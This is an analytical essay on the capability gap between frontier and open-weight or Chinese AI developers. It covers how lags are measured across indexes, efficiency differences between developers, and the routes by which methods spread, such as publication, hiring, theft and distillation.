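*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite trend. It divides the history of language models into three eras, with a separate set of benchmarks for each: early scaling, reasoning, and the recent "agentic" models that carry out long tasks with tools. It finds that the gap moves in cycles, widening when a leading company makes an advance and closing as the others work out what it did. In each new era, open-weight developers took half as long as in the previous one to match the first closed model.

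Both findings can be true because they measure different gaps. Cloutier and colleagues measure the time until another developer matches the model that opened an era. By then the leader has usually released better models, and Epoch measures the gap to those. For example, DeepSeek's R1 passed OpenAI's first reasoning model but not the full o1. Three eras are also very little evidence for a trend.

Several estimates from the autumn of 2026, listed in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, suggest that the gap widened again. In September, Mozilla put open-weight models three to six months behind. An Epoch report put GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. The highest figure, nine months, is a forecast of what could happen if tighter chip controls and new defences against distillation slow Chinese developers down. Even nine months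 would be well within the range of gaps since 2023, so these estimates do not yet show that the relationship between the two groups has changed.

### Why an 8-point gap can be a four-month lag

Dividing the gap by the rate of progress does not seem to give the lag that Epoch reports for open-weight models. At 14 points a year, 8 points of progress should take almost seven months, but Epoch reports a lag of four. The difference comes mainly from how Epoch defines catching up.

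A follower's lag is the time between its model's release and the last date on which the leader's best model scored no better. The result depends heavily on what counts as "no better". For example, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released on 24 April 2026, scores 149.2 in Epoch's September table. GPT-5 passed that level on 7 August 2025 with a score of 150, so if any higher score counts as better, V4 Pro was eight and a half months behind.

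For its comparison of countries, however, Epoch treats two models as equal if their scores are within one point. V4 Pro then counts as level with GPT-5, and the lag starts only on 7 October 2025, when GPT-5 Pro reached 150.3, which makes it six and a half months. The one-point tolerance shortens the lag by two months because the frontier rises in steps and this step was tiny. DeepSeek's own estimate was lower still, at three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

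Epoch uses a more generous rule for open-weight models. It repeatedly resamples its benchmark results and recomputes all the scores each time. Epoch counts an open-weight model as having plausibly caught up if it beats an earlier record model in at least 5 per cent of the samples. An open-weight model can therefore pass even if it is probably several points worse.

The 8-point gap, which includes no such allowance, is the average difference between the best scores on each day, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11 points. When Epoch requires the open-weight model to score higher outright, the average lag rises from four months to six, close to the seven that the trend implies. The remaining month probably arises because releases are unevenly timed and the frontier does not follow the trend exactly.

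Epoch's rule is reasonable for its purpose because it avoids reporting differences that the data don't support. But under this rule, uncertain scores make followers look closer to the leader, so better measurement alone could increase the reported lag. The six-month figure is more useful for judging whether a leader's advantage lasts.

All of these lags look backward. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes them from the forward-looking gap, which is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The two are the same only if the follower keeps up the pace that the leader had over the same stretch, because the forward-looking one depends on the follower's speed:

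forward-looking lag = capability gap / speed of the follower

When Kimi K3 came out, scaling01 put its backward-looking lag at 4.4 to 5.3 months. The forward-looking estimate, of how long Chinese developers would take to match Mythos Preview, was longer. Anthropic had announced that model on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected partners. If Chinese developers continued on their trend, they would match it in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement, with a range of roughly nine to 14 months. Moonshot and Z.ai were improving faster than the Chinese average and would take a little under nine months on their own trends. A leader needs a forward-looking estimate to know how long its advantage will last, but most published figures look backward because a forecast requires an assumption about how fast developers will improve.

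### One model, two very different lags

The choice of index can affect the measured lag even more than the choice of rule. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb measures how much earlier a closed model had matched each new open-weight record on the Artificial Analysis index. The table compares four lags with those that the same rule gives on Epoch's September scores. Three are yaroslavvb's, and the fourth is derived from the release dates that scaling01 gives for Kimi K3.

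| Open-weight model | Release | Lag on the Artificial Analysis index | Lag on the ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 9.8 months | 3.4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 2.2 months | 8.5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 3.4 months | 6.9 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1.2 months | 4.4 months |

On the Artificial Analysis index, open-weight developers went from ten months behind to one or two, and seemed about to catch up. On the ECI, their lag was smaller in 2024 than in 2026. Both the size of the lag and the direction of change differ between the two indexes, so whether the gap is closing or widening depends on which one is used.

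scaling01 prefers the ECI for general capability. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index, 58 per cent by weight, consists of tasks for agents and short programming problems. These skills are visible to customers and respond well to training that rewards correct results, so a follower has good reason to concentrate on them. The ECI does not depend on weights that someone has chosen, and it takes the difficulty of each benchmark into account. The Artificial Analysis index still tracks users' experience well, in scaling01's view, because it concentrates on economically useful work. A company choosing a model for routine programming may reasonably care more about the short lag than the long one.

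Revisions to an index can also change the measured gap. Artificial Analysis revised its index in October 2026, which widened the gap between the best closed and the best open-weight model from 3 points to 12. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese models did worse on some of the added benchmarks, including one that measures how likely a model is to make up an answer. By late November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Part of that 18-point gap comes from a real advance by Anthropic and part from the new mix of tests, so comparing it with a gap from the summer would mix up the two.

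### What public scores miss

Tuning to well-known tests could make followers look several months closer than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on nine public benchmarks and eight whose questions are private. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. If the private tests are the fairer comparison, the usual figures understate the lag by about four months. But the two groups of benchmarks may differ in other ways, such as difficulty or the skills they cover, so tuning may not explain the whole difference.

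A single score also hides differences between fields. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks. According to scaling01, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. It came first in a web page design contest. It matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI programs run fast on graphics chips, a skill that helps researchers test new ideas more cheaply. However, Moonshot's list included no demanding mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. So the lag was zero in some fields and more than seven months in at least one. Whether a lag matters depends on the field, because a follower that equals the leader at programming chips could speed up its own research while it still trails in mathematics.

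The largest omission is models that developers have but have not released. Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. According to Anthropic's report on the model, employees had access from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. Epoch's table does not include it. scaling01 estimates the model's ECI at 161, with a 90 per cent interval from 158 to 166, while the highest public score on the day of the announcement was 158.6. Anthropic's first general release at that level was Fable 5, on 9 June, three and a half months after employees got access to Mythos.

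If the February version was already as strong as the one Anthropic announced, Anthropic probably had the best AI system now known to have existed at the time for 58 days, until OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April. Counting those days for Anthropic would reduce OpenAI's share of the 635 days from 94 to 85 per cent. However, this adjusts only for Anthropic's time with an unreleased system, and OpenAI must also have had GPT-5.5 Pro for some time before releasing it. Nobody outside the two companies can say which of them was ahead internally in March 2026.

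Rivals also closed this hidden lead quickly. Transformer judged GPT-5.5 about as capable as Mythos, or slightly less, at carrying out a cyberattack. OpenAI released it 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos and about two months after Anthropic's employees started using Mythos. Sixteen days is too short to develop a model in response, so OpenAI must already have been at a similar point.

Safety concerns give developers more reason to hold models back, especially models that are good at attacking computer systems. In November 2026, according to PYMNTS, OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers after the model found 81 previously unknown, serious flaws in Firefox during testing. scaling01 suspects that Kimi K3 seemed to catch up in July mainly because OpenAI and Anthropic were withholding their newest models, and adds that American companies' longer safety testing may account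 for about a month of delay. Both companies released much stronger models within four months, which fits this suspicion, though they may have finished those models after July. Followers have unreleased models too, but release delays probably affect the leaders more, because theirs are the models that raise new safety questions. A company can also use an unreleased model in its own research, so the time between first internal use and a rival's equivalent may matter more than the time between public releases.

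## How much of the difference between developers comes from their methods?

A study of 809 language models attributes most of the improvement in the best models between 2023 and early 2025 to training compute. This finding does not show how much methods contribute to the gap between leading companies at a given time. Those companies all have a great deal of compute and keep their methods secret, and estimates of their efficiency are too uncertain to rank them.

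### How different current methods are

Open-weight models show how modern transformers are usually built. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual components, including rotary position encodings, which mark each token's position in the text, and RMSNorm, which keeps the numbers inside the model within a stable range. Frontier models may also use mixture-of-experts, in which only some of the parameters are used for each token. Researchers have published all of these methods, so any developer can use them.

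Gundlach and colleagues also measured how much such choices matter by changing one component of a small transformer at a time and recording how much compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most changes made a difference of less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so all the changes together, including the switch to the transformer from the older design it replaced, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, rather than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Developers whose architectures differ only in such details should therefore get similar results from the same compute.

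Differences in training data may be larger. Most of the older collections of web text that Gundlach and colleagues cite differ in efficiency by at most a factor of three, but one newer collection's creators claim a tenfold gain. A company that is much better at selecting text could gain more from that selection than from all the architectural changes since 2017.

Companies disclose little about how they train their models. For large closed models, outsiders often don't know the number of parameters or training tokens, let alone how the developer chose the text. Mertens and colleagues needed both numbers for their study of "secret sauce", but for the largest closed models they found only one source, the website LifeArchitect.AI, whose figures are estimates.

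### Whether different models learn the same things

If models built in different ways end up alike, differences in method may not matter much to what a model learns. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that models are becoming more alike in their representations, the lists of numbers by which they encode inputs such as pictures or sentences. It reports that as image models and language models grow, they increasingly agree on which things are similar, and suggests that all of them are converging on one statistical model of reality.

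One common test uses photographs with captions. For each photograph, researchers find the ten other photographs that an image model represents most similarly. For its caption, they find the ten other captions that a language model represents most similarly. They count how many of those ten captions belong to the ten photographs. With 1,000 photographs, about 1 per cent of the captions would match by chance if the models were unrelated. Other tests compare the whole pattern of distances between items.

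*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found two flaws in the evidence. Larger models represent each item with more numbers, which raises some similarity scores even between unrelated models. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 80 layers each allow 6,400 comparisons, so they are more likely than two smaller models to get a high score by chance. To correct for both flaws, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions, recomputed the scores, and counted only similarity above the level that chance produced. After this correction, the growing similarity in the overall pattern largely disappeared. The models still had the same items as close neighbours, but the distances between items did not match.

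Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that this correction can remove a real trend when it is applied to the best match over all layers. In one family of language models, it turned a positive trend with size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). The trend kept its sign when they compared fixed layers instead, so they regard convergence on the overall pattern as an open question. They also reconsider the finding in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) that agreement on neighbours collapses in larger collections of items. At least part of the collapse occurs because the ten nearest neighbours in a larger collection are much closer to the item, which makes the test stricter.

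Even if two models agreed completely about which items are neighbours, that would be weak evidence that they are equally capable. Two students may agree that a whale is more like a dolphin than a shark, although only one of them could pass a biology exam. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that a stronger version of the hypothesis may require examining how models use their representations in tasks.

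Comparing models' mistakes comes closer to this. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. Across 349 models on another, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even when different companies had built them on different architectures.

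Whether two models came from the same company made surprisingly little difference to how often they agreed on their errors. On the first leaderboard, after adjusting for accuracy, models from the same company agreed only about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies. On the second, the difference was about 7 points. Some of the agreement may come from the questions rather than the models, since accurate models mostly fail on questions with a very tempting wrong answer or an error in the answer key. But if the leading companies built their models in very different ways, we would expect each company's models to make more distinctive mistakes. The results are consistent with most developers using similar methods, some more efficiently than others.

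### How much efficiency differs between developers

Mertens and colleagues tried to measure that efficiency. They collected the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. They then fitted this equation:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The left side of the equation is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, corrected for guessing. Ten times the compute multiplies the odds by 2.2, which would raise a score of 50 per cent to 69. The period effect represents progress shared across the field. Each developer's effect can also be converted into compute. An effect of 0.79 raises the odds as much as ten times the compute does.

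The study compares every developer with a group of small ones. The table shows the factors that its coefficients imply.

| Developer | Efficiency compared with small developers | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 times | Yes |
| Microsoft | 61 times | Yes |
| 01.AI | 23 times | Yes |
| xAI | 13 times | No |
| OpenAI | 10 times | No |
| Anthropic | 9 times | No |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7 times | Yes |
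| Google | 6 times | Yes |
| Meta | 5 times | Weakly |
| DeepSeek | 2 times | No |

The 61-fold figure therefore doesn't measure how far one leading company can be ahead of another. Nvidia and Microsoft have the highest factors, but neither has held the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index since GPT-4 came out. The counting method may also overstate the efficiency of developers of small models. It includes only the operations used to train the model itself, so a small model that learns from the answers of a large teacher model looks very efficient because the compute that went into the teacher is left out.

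The estimates for companies that compete at the frontier are extremely uncertain. The standard error on OpenAI's effect is so large that the company could be anywhere from a fifth as efficient as a small developer to more than 500 times as efficient.

The ranking also changes with the size of the models. In the full sample, Microsoft is about six times as efficient as OpenAI. Among the larger models from major developers, the study's coefficients imply that OpenAI is about three times as efficient as Microsoft, four times as efficient as Google and about 30 times as efficient as Meta. That group has only 61 models, and the compute figures for the closed ones are mostly guesses. Still, these results do not support the idea that methods matter only for small models.

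Efficiency varies almost as widely within a company. After adjusting for developer and period, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th. Some of this variation comes from specialisation, because a model trained for programming may do badly on a general test, and some probably comes from errors in the compute figures. But if a company's secret were a method it could apply at will, its models should be more alike. Mertens and colleagues think the variation may reflect experimentation and the general uncertainty of training.

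### What the figure of 80 to 90 per cent means

The study's best-known result, that compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier, comes from comparing two models. Compute accounts for 77 per cent of estimated performance for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period in the data, and 88 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last period.

GPT-4.5 used roughly 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 and scored 85 per cent, compared with Llama 2's 30. On the equation's logarithmic scale, the improvement was 2.5. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3, while differences between the two models that these factors don't explain subtracted 1.3. GPT-4.5 was less efficient relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 was relative to Meta's, but its extra compute more than made up for this.

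This comparison shows how the frontier moved over about two years, but it cannot show why one company is ahead of another at the same date. If two companies each increased their compute 5,000-fold, compute would explain nearly all of their progress but none of the difference between them. A secret method that doubled one company's efficiency would be a small gain next to the increase in compute, but it could put that company ahead.

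Llama 2 70B is also an odd starting point, because GPT-4 had come out in March 2023 and was a better model. GPT-4 presumably used much more compute, so compute at the frontier must have grown by much less than a factor of 5,000 over this period. The frontier score also rose by less, and it is unclear what share of that improvement compute would explain.

Mertens and colleagues also estimate how much of the variation across all the models each factor explains, which is more relevant to differences between developers. Compute explains 32 per cent across the whole sample and 45 per cent among major developers. Developer effects explain 14 to 34 per cent, depending on which models the sample includes, although the paper's introduction gives a narrower range of 14 to 18. A residual specific to each model accounts for another 32 to 47 per cent. Compute is the largest factor they can identify, but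 in most samples it explains less than half of the variation.

Some of the study's choices have little effect on its results. Without the figures from LifeArchitect.AI, DeepSeek-V3 becomes the best recent model in the data, but compute still makes the largest contribution to the improvement. On a mathematics benchmark, compute accounts for 73 to 75 per cent of performance at the frontier, and models from the same company differ even more than they do on MMLU-Pro.

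Other limits are more serious. The data end in March 2025, and the main analysis excludes reasoning models for lack of figures on the compute they use while answering. That leaves out OpenAI's lead in reasoning, the clearest recent example of one company having a method before the others. When the ten reasoning models with available data are included, progress at the frontier depends less on training compute, although it remains the main factor.

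The study also estimates a single effect for each developer over the whole period, so it cannot show whether an advantage lasts. Suppose a company invents a method and keeps it secret for six months before everyone else adopts it. The equation would attribute some of the gain to the company, some to progress shared by the field and some to individual models. The developer effect could then be small even if secret methods determined who led at every moment. It could also be large for a company that was far ahead in 2023 and has since lost its advantage.

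### Methods that pay off at scale

A method can give a larger advantage to a developer with more compute. Researchers usually describe progress with a power law, in which a model's error falls as compute rises. Suppose the error is C^−0.05 with an old method and C^−0.06 with a new one, where C is compute in some unit. The methods are equally good at one unit. To match the new method's error at C units, the old one needs C^(0.06/0.05), or C^1.2, units. That is C^0.2 times as much compute, which is about 4 times as much at 1,000 units and about 16 times as much at a million.

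Gundlach and colleagues found a difference of this kind between the transformer and the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target, but only 1/29 to reach a harder one. If the trend continues to the scale of large models in 2023, the transformer would be about 350 times as efficient as the LSTM. Developers also learned to divide their compute better between a larger model and more training text. This improvement also mattered more at scale, and was worth a factor of 3.7 by 2023. Together, the two changes account for 88 per cent of the gains the study could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. Changes to the transformer since 2017 hardly affected the exponent.

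The evidence for the exponents is thin. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model, and extrapolating that far turns a small error in an exponent into a large error in the result. The two changes would still account for most of the gains if the difference between the exponents were 25 per cent larger or smaller. But Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted changing exponents to data on past models and found that changes in the exponents contributed almost nothing. Mertens and colleagues found no significant change in the value of compute either, although their data begin five years after the transformer appeared. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the case for scale-dependent progress conclusive, which seems too strong.

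If better methods help more when a developer has more compute, it is hard to separate methods from compute as sources of a lead. A small rival that learned a large company's secret would gain less from it than the company does. The rival might not even recognise a good idea, because the idea would look unimpressive in a small experiment. Some methods could make small models worse and large ones better, and only a developer with enough compute to run a large test would find out. A brilliant team with few chips might also gain little from its own discoveries. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme version, in which better algorithms increase capability only as long as there is enough training compute to use them.

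Google and its laboratory DeepMind published both of these changes, so the advantage from them did not come from secrecy. The developers with the most compute gained the most. A company that made a comparable discovery today could keep it secret.

### How much time a better method is worth

A general formula converts an advantage in efficiency into a calendar lag. If two developers have equal compute, the leader's methods are k times as efficient and the effective compute of both grows by a factor of g each year, the lag is

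ln k / ln g years.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses estimates that the compute in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year and that better methods multiplied the value of that compute by 2.8 a year. Together, these give growth of about 14 times a year, which the table rounds to 15. The table compares this with the growth of a follower whose compute also grows fivefold a year but whose methods don't improve.

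| Leader's advantage in efficiency | Lag if effective compute grows 15 times a year | Lag if it grows 5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months | 5 months |
| 3 times | 5 months | 8 months |
| 10 times | 10 months | 17 months |
| 61 times | 18 months | 31 months |

Because the formula uses logarithms, even a very large advantage gives a fairly modest amount of time. A secret that gives a tenfold advantage provides only about twice as much time as one that gives a threefold advantage. These figures assume that the follower never learns the secret, so they are upper limits for a rival that keeps pace in compute.

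The same formula can convert a measured lead into an efficiency advantage. Rivals have typically matched OpenAI's record models after 108 days. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, that lead corresponds to an advantage of about 2.2 times. Somewhat better methods or about twice as many chips could explain it, and an earlier release date could produce the same lead without either. A 61-fold efficiency advantage over an otherwise equal rival would have produced a lead of a year and a half, far longer than any leading company has held since 2023.

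If a shortage of chips or electricity slowed the growth of compute, a developer with a secret method would stay ahead for longer, even if the method were no better than before.

These lags stay constant only if the advantage does. If the new method has a better exponent, the lag grows without any new discovery. In the example with exponents of 0.05 and 0.06, the new method puts its user six months ahead when both developers have 1,000 units of effective compute, measured by the old method, and a year ahead when both have a million. Each year of growth adds about two and a half months to the lag, whatever the growth rate. A single secret could therefore produce a slowly widening lead, as long as nobody else discovered it and its advantage continued at larger scales. This would take unusually good secrecy and an unusual discovery, since the switch to the transformer is the only change of architecture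 whose advantage is known to have grown with scale.

### Whether followers catch up anyway

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue that leads will matter less over time because each increase in compute improves a model by less than the one before. They call models with small budgets "meek" and expect them to approach the performance of the best. Their argument measures performance by loss, which is a score for how badly a model predicts text:

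loss = 1,070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

No model can get below 1.7, because text is partly unpredictable. As compute grows, a model gets closer to this floor and has less room to improve.

One analysis compares a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one that starts at the same level and increases its spending about 3.6-fold every year. Both benefit equally from better chips and better methods. Under these assumptions, the gap in loss widens for a little over three years and then shrinks. After ten years, the developer with growing spending spends more than 300,000 times as much as the other, but the gap in loss is less than half of its peak.

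The calendar lag grows instead. On the same assumptions, the smaller developer takes almost twice as long to reach any given level, so it would reach the leader's ten-year level more than nine years after the leader did. The argument therefore shows only that the lag comes to matter less on this measure.

It also assumes that all developers have the same methods, so it leaves out technical divergence. The mathematics would still apply if methods differed. If a company's secrets made its effective compute grow faster than its rivals' forever, the rivals would still approach the same minimum loss, so the gap in loss would eventually close. To keep the gap open, a method would have to do something other than predict the same text more efficiently.

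Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson acknowledge that newer methods may teach models skills that are rare or absent in human writing. These methods include reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text that models generate. Their evidence on past models is mixed. The best of the models that are cheap to use have moved quickly towards the frontier. But for models of a fixed size, a rough stand-in for fixed training compute, the gap to the frontier seems to have stayed constant or widened.

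A year later, the same research group showed that whether the gap closes depends on how it is measured. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gap must eventually close on any measure with an upper limit, such as a percentage score. On a measure without a limit, it generally stays open unless the measure grows extremely slowly with compute. The paper gives the example of two software engineers who use AI. One measures how often the AI completes a task of a fixed length, and will see less and less difference between models because no success rate can exceed 100 per cent. The other measures how long a task the AI can handle with an acceptable error rate, and may keep seeing a difference indefinitely.

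Two models that differ only slightly on single steps can differ greatly on long tasks. If one model gets 99 per cent of steps right and another 99.9 per cent, they differ by less than one percentage point on a test of single steps. In a task of 100 steps where any mistake causes failure, the first would succeed about 37 per cent of the time and the second about 90 per cent. Closing such a gap through compute alone would take far more of it, since Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute.

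They also report that an index that combines many benchmarks, as the ECI does, rises roughly in line with the logarithm of compute. On such a scale, a constant efficiency advantage produces a constant gap, which is consistent with OpenAI's fairly stable margin of about 3 points from 2024 to 2026. For a routine service such as translation, a follower close to the upper limit of performance may be good enough. But even a constant advantage could continue to matter in attacking and defending computer systems, where performance has no obvious upper limit because each side has to beat the other rather than reach a fixed standard.

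## How do methods and abilities pass from one developer to another?

An efficiency advantage stays constant only if rivals never learn the methods behind it. They can learn them by reading a paper, downloading a model, hiring someone who helped build it, training on its answers, stealing it, or making the same discovery themselves. Sometimes they only need to hear that something works. A different architecture blocks almost none of these routes completely, but secrecy blocks more, and the leading American developers have become much more secretive.

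| Route | What the follower gets | Rough speed | What blocks it | Does a different architecture stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Methods | Months, mostly for building and training | Secrecy, or the follower's lack of chips and skills | No |
| Open weights | The trained model | Hours | The developer's refusal to release it | No, the architecture comes with the model |
| Hiring | Know-how, including what failed | Months to years | Pay, loyalty and contracts | Partly |
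| Distillation | Selected abilities | Weeks to months after release | Restricted access and hidden reasoning | Rarely |
| Theft | The trained model, perhaps the code | Days | Security | No |
| Rediscovery | The same method or an equivalent | Months for most ideas | Too little compute for experiments | Partly |
| Knowing that it works | A direction for research | At once | Hiding the result | No |

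### How GPT-3 spread

OpenAI published GPT-3, the predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, in May 2020. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) traces how other developers came to have similar models. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3's publication. Meta released the first successful replication, OPT-175B, in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3's publication. Cottier counted a model as a replication only if its developer trained it from scratch with the same architecture and it performed within 2 per cent of GPT-3.

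The 23 months overstate how long rivals were unable to copy GPT-3, because most developers who could have copied it preferred to build something new. Cottier found nine similar models that came before OPT-175B, all of them variations on GPT-3 rather than copies. Some developers also kept their models secret for a time. He estimates that DeepMind could have published its Gopher paper nine months earlier than it did.

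Compute was the main obstacle, and in a typical project it cost about 16 times as much as salaries. Expertise was the second, since a team needed at least two years of combined experience in training models with billions of parameters. Money could partly replace skill. With $10 million for compute, about four people with that experience would have been enough, but with $2 million a team would have needed talent and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. Waiting also lowered the cost. Cottier estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million and that Meta's cost less, at $1.7 million, partly because Meta used newer chips.

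Data and algorithmic ideas delayed hardly any developers, but this was because developers had published most of the ideas. The study therefore shows how fast methods spread when their inventors describe them, and is a poor guide to how fast they spread otherwise. Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor the research on scaling behind it, another developer would have reached the same point in about six months, with a 90 per cent interval of one to 18 months.

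Publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped up the spread most. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips. According to Cottier, they had not appreciated how useful such a model would be, or how predictably models improve as they get larger. His best guess is that GPT-3 brought their own work forward by six months. The most valuable thing OpenAI revealed to its strongest rivals was therefore that scaling worked. A developer can hardly keep that secret once it sells a product, and knowing it helps rivals whatever architecture they use.

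### Papers, downloads, staff and theft

Cottier thought it 70 per cent likely that the leading developers would publish less, and they have. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or architecture. American companies now keep most of their designs secret, while many leading Chinese models are open-weight.

Methods spread more easily from developers that release their models' weights than from those that don't. Anyone can examine the architecture of an open-weight model, though the download doesn't include the training data or a record of what failed. An American developer can therefore borrow a Chinese improvement within weeks, while the Chinese developer cannot see the American developer's improvements. The borrowing seems to extend to training data. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a claim by the South China Morning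 Post that Thinking Machines, an American developer, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data. A leader that keeps its own methods secret and learns from what its followers publish can stay ahead even if they are equally inventive.

Staff know things that no paper contains, such as which promising ideas failed and how to rescue a failing training run. A small group can be enough. Meta's core team for OPT-175B had 11 people, compared with OpenAI's 25 for GPT-3. But a new company also needs money and chips. Several people who built GPT-3 left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, and they did not pass GPT-4 until 2024. An established rival that hires the same people can use what they know much sooner. Companies struggle to keep this knowledge secret, especially in California, where courts refuse to enforce most contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor.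 Some of a researcher's experience applies only to one design, but judgement about data, testing and experiments applies to nearly all of them.

Theft would be the fastest route, because a thief who copies a model's parameters and the code to run it gets all its abilities at once. It would also save most of the expense. Cottier estimated that even the largest worthwhile use of a model like GPT-3 would need only about a fifth as much spending on compute as developing it. He found no sign that espionage or staff leaks played a part in the cases he studied. Stolen parameters don't give the thief the skill to build the next model, so a single theft would close the gap only until the victim's next advance.

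### Transfer between unlike architectures

Whether an unusual architecture protects a leading developer depends on what a follower has access to. Distillation needs only the leading model's answers, so it works even when the two models have different architectures. A follower that also has the model's parameters can transfer much more at low cost, but only if the architectures are similar enough.

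Averaging parameters is the most demanding method, because the models must all derive from the same earlier model. In *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures*, Hauzenberger, Schmidinger and colleagues (2026) used it to combine models that had started from the same parameters and then specialized in fields such as mathematics and programming.

A developer can join two models, even if their designs differ, by training a small network that translates one model's internal representations into a form the other can use. Many language models gained the ability to interpret images this way. However, the developer needs access to the internals of both models, so it cannot do this with a rival's closed model.

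Researchers have also converted trained transformers into state-space models (SSMs), such as Mamba. A transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. State-space models instead keep a running summary of fixed size, so they need much less computation on long texts. *Transformers to SSMs* (2024) describes converting a small transformer into a Mamba model with 3 billion tokens of training data, less than 1 per cent of the usual amount. The result performed nearly as well as the original and better than other non-transformer models of its size.

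Moudgil, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention to Mamba*, removed all attention from a transformer with a billion parameters. They first trained a simpler mechanism to imitate the attention layers, then used that mechanism as the starting point for Mamba layers. They copied the rest of the model unchanged. The conversion took about 33 hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips and used 10 billion tokens, about 3 per cent of the number used to train the original.

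The converted model predicted text almost as well as the original. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, was 14.01, compared with 13.86. But it was much worse at guessing the last word of a passage, getting 33 per cent right instead of 42. In about 80 per cent of these passages, the missing word has already appeared, so a model that can look back at the exact text has an advantage over one that keeps only a summary. When Moudgil and colleagues skipped the intermediate step and distilled straight into Mamba, the perplexity stayed above 100, which is too high for a model to be useful.

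Skill in mathematics and programming has been harder to transfer. Hauzenberger and colleagues found that earlier converted models often matched their teachers at understanding language but fell behind at solving problems and writing code. Their own method often recovers most of the teacher's performance, with teachers of around 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their converted models still use attention for the most recent tokens and the first four, so the change of architecture is only partial.

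All these conversions reuse the teacher's parameters, but some designs can't use them directly. *On Subquadratic Architectures* (2026) explains that one version of the xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM, can inherit the parameters of a transformer's attention layers, while another has no corresponding parts. Moudgil and colleagues had to modify Mamba-2 before it could inherit them.

A developer can convert a model to another architecture with little compute if it has the weights, as it does for its own models and open-weight ones. To copy a closed model's abilities, a follower has to train its own base model and then train it on the leader's answers, but it would have to train a base model anyway. An unusual architecture protects its owner mainly if it can do something that other architectures do badly. Mamba's weak recall compared with transformers is a small example of such a difference.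 If a leader found a design that could do what transformers cannot, a rival's transformer would learn only part of the skill from the leader's answers, and the rival would still have to find the design.

### What distillation gives a follower

A few thousand good answers from one model can be useful for training another. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a November 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them to make 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. OpenAI had released the first version of o1 two months earlier. A model cannot gain much new knowledge from so few examples, but it can probably learn from them how to use what it already has.

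However, distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and the student model still needs a great deal of compute. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. A follower also can't distil a model while its developer uses it only internally.

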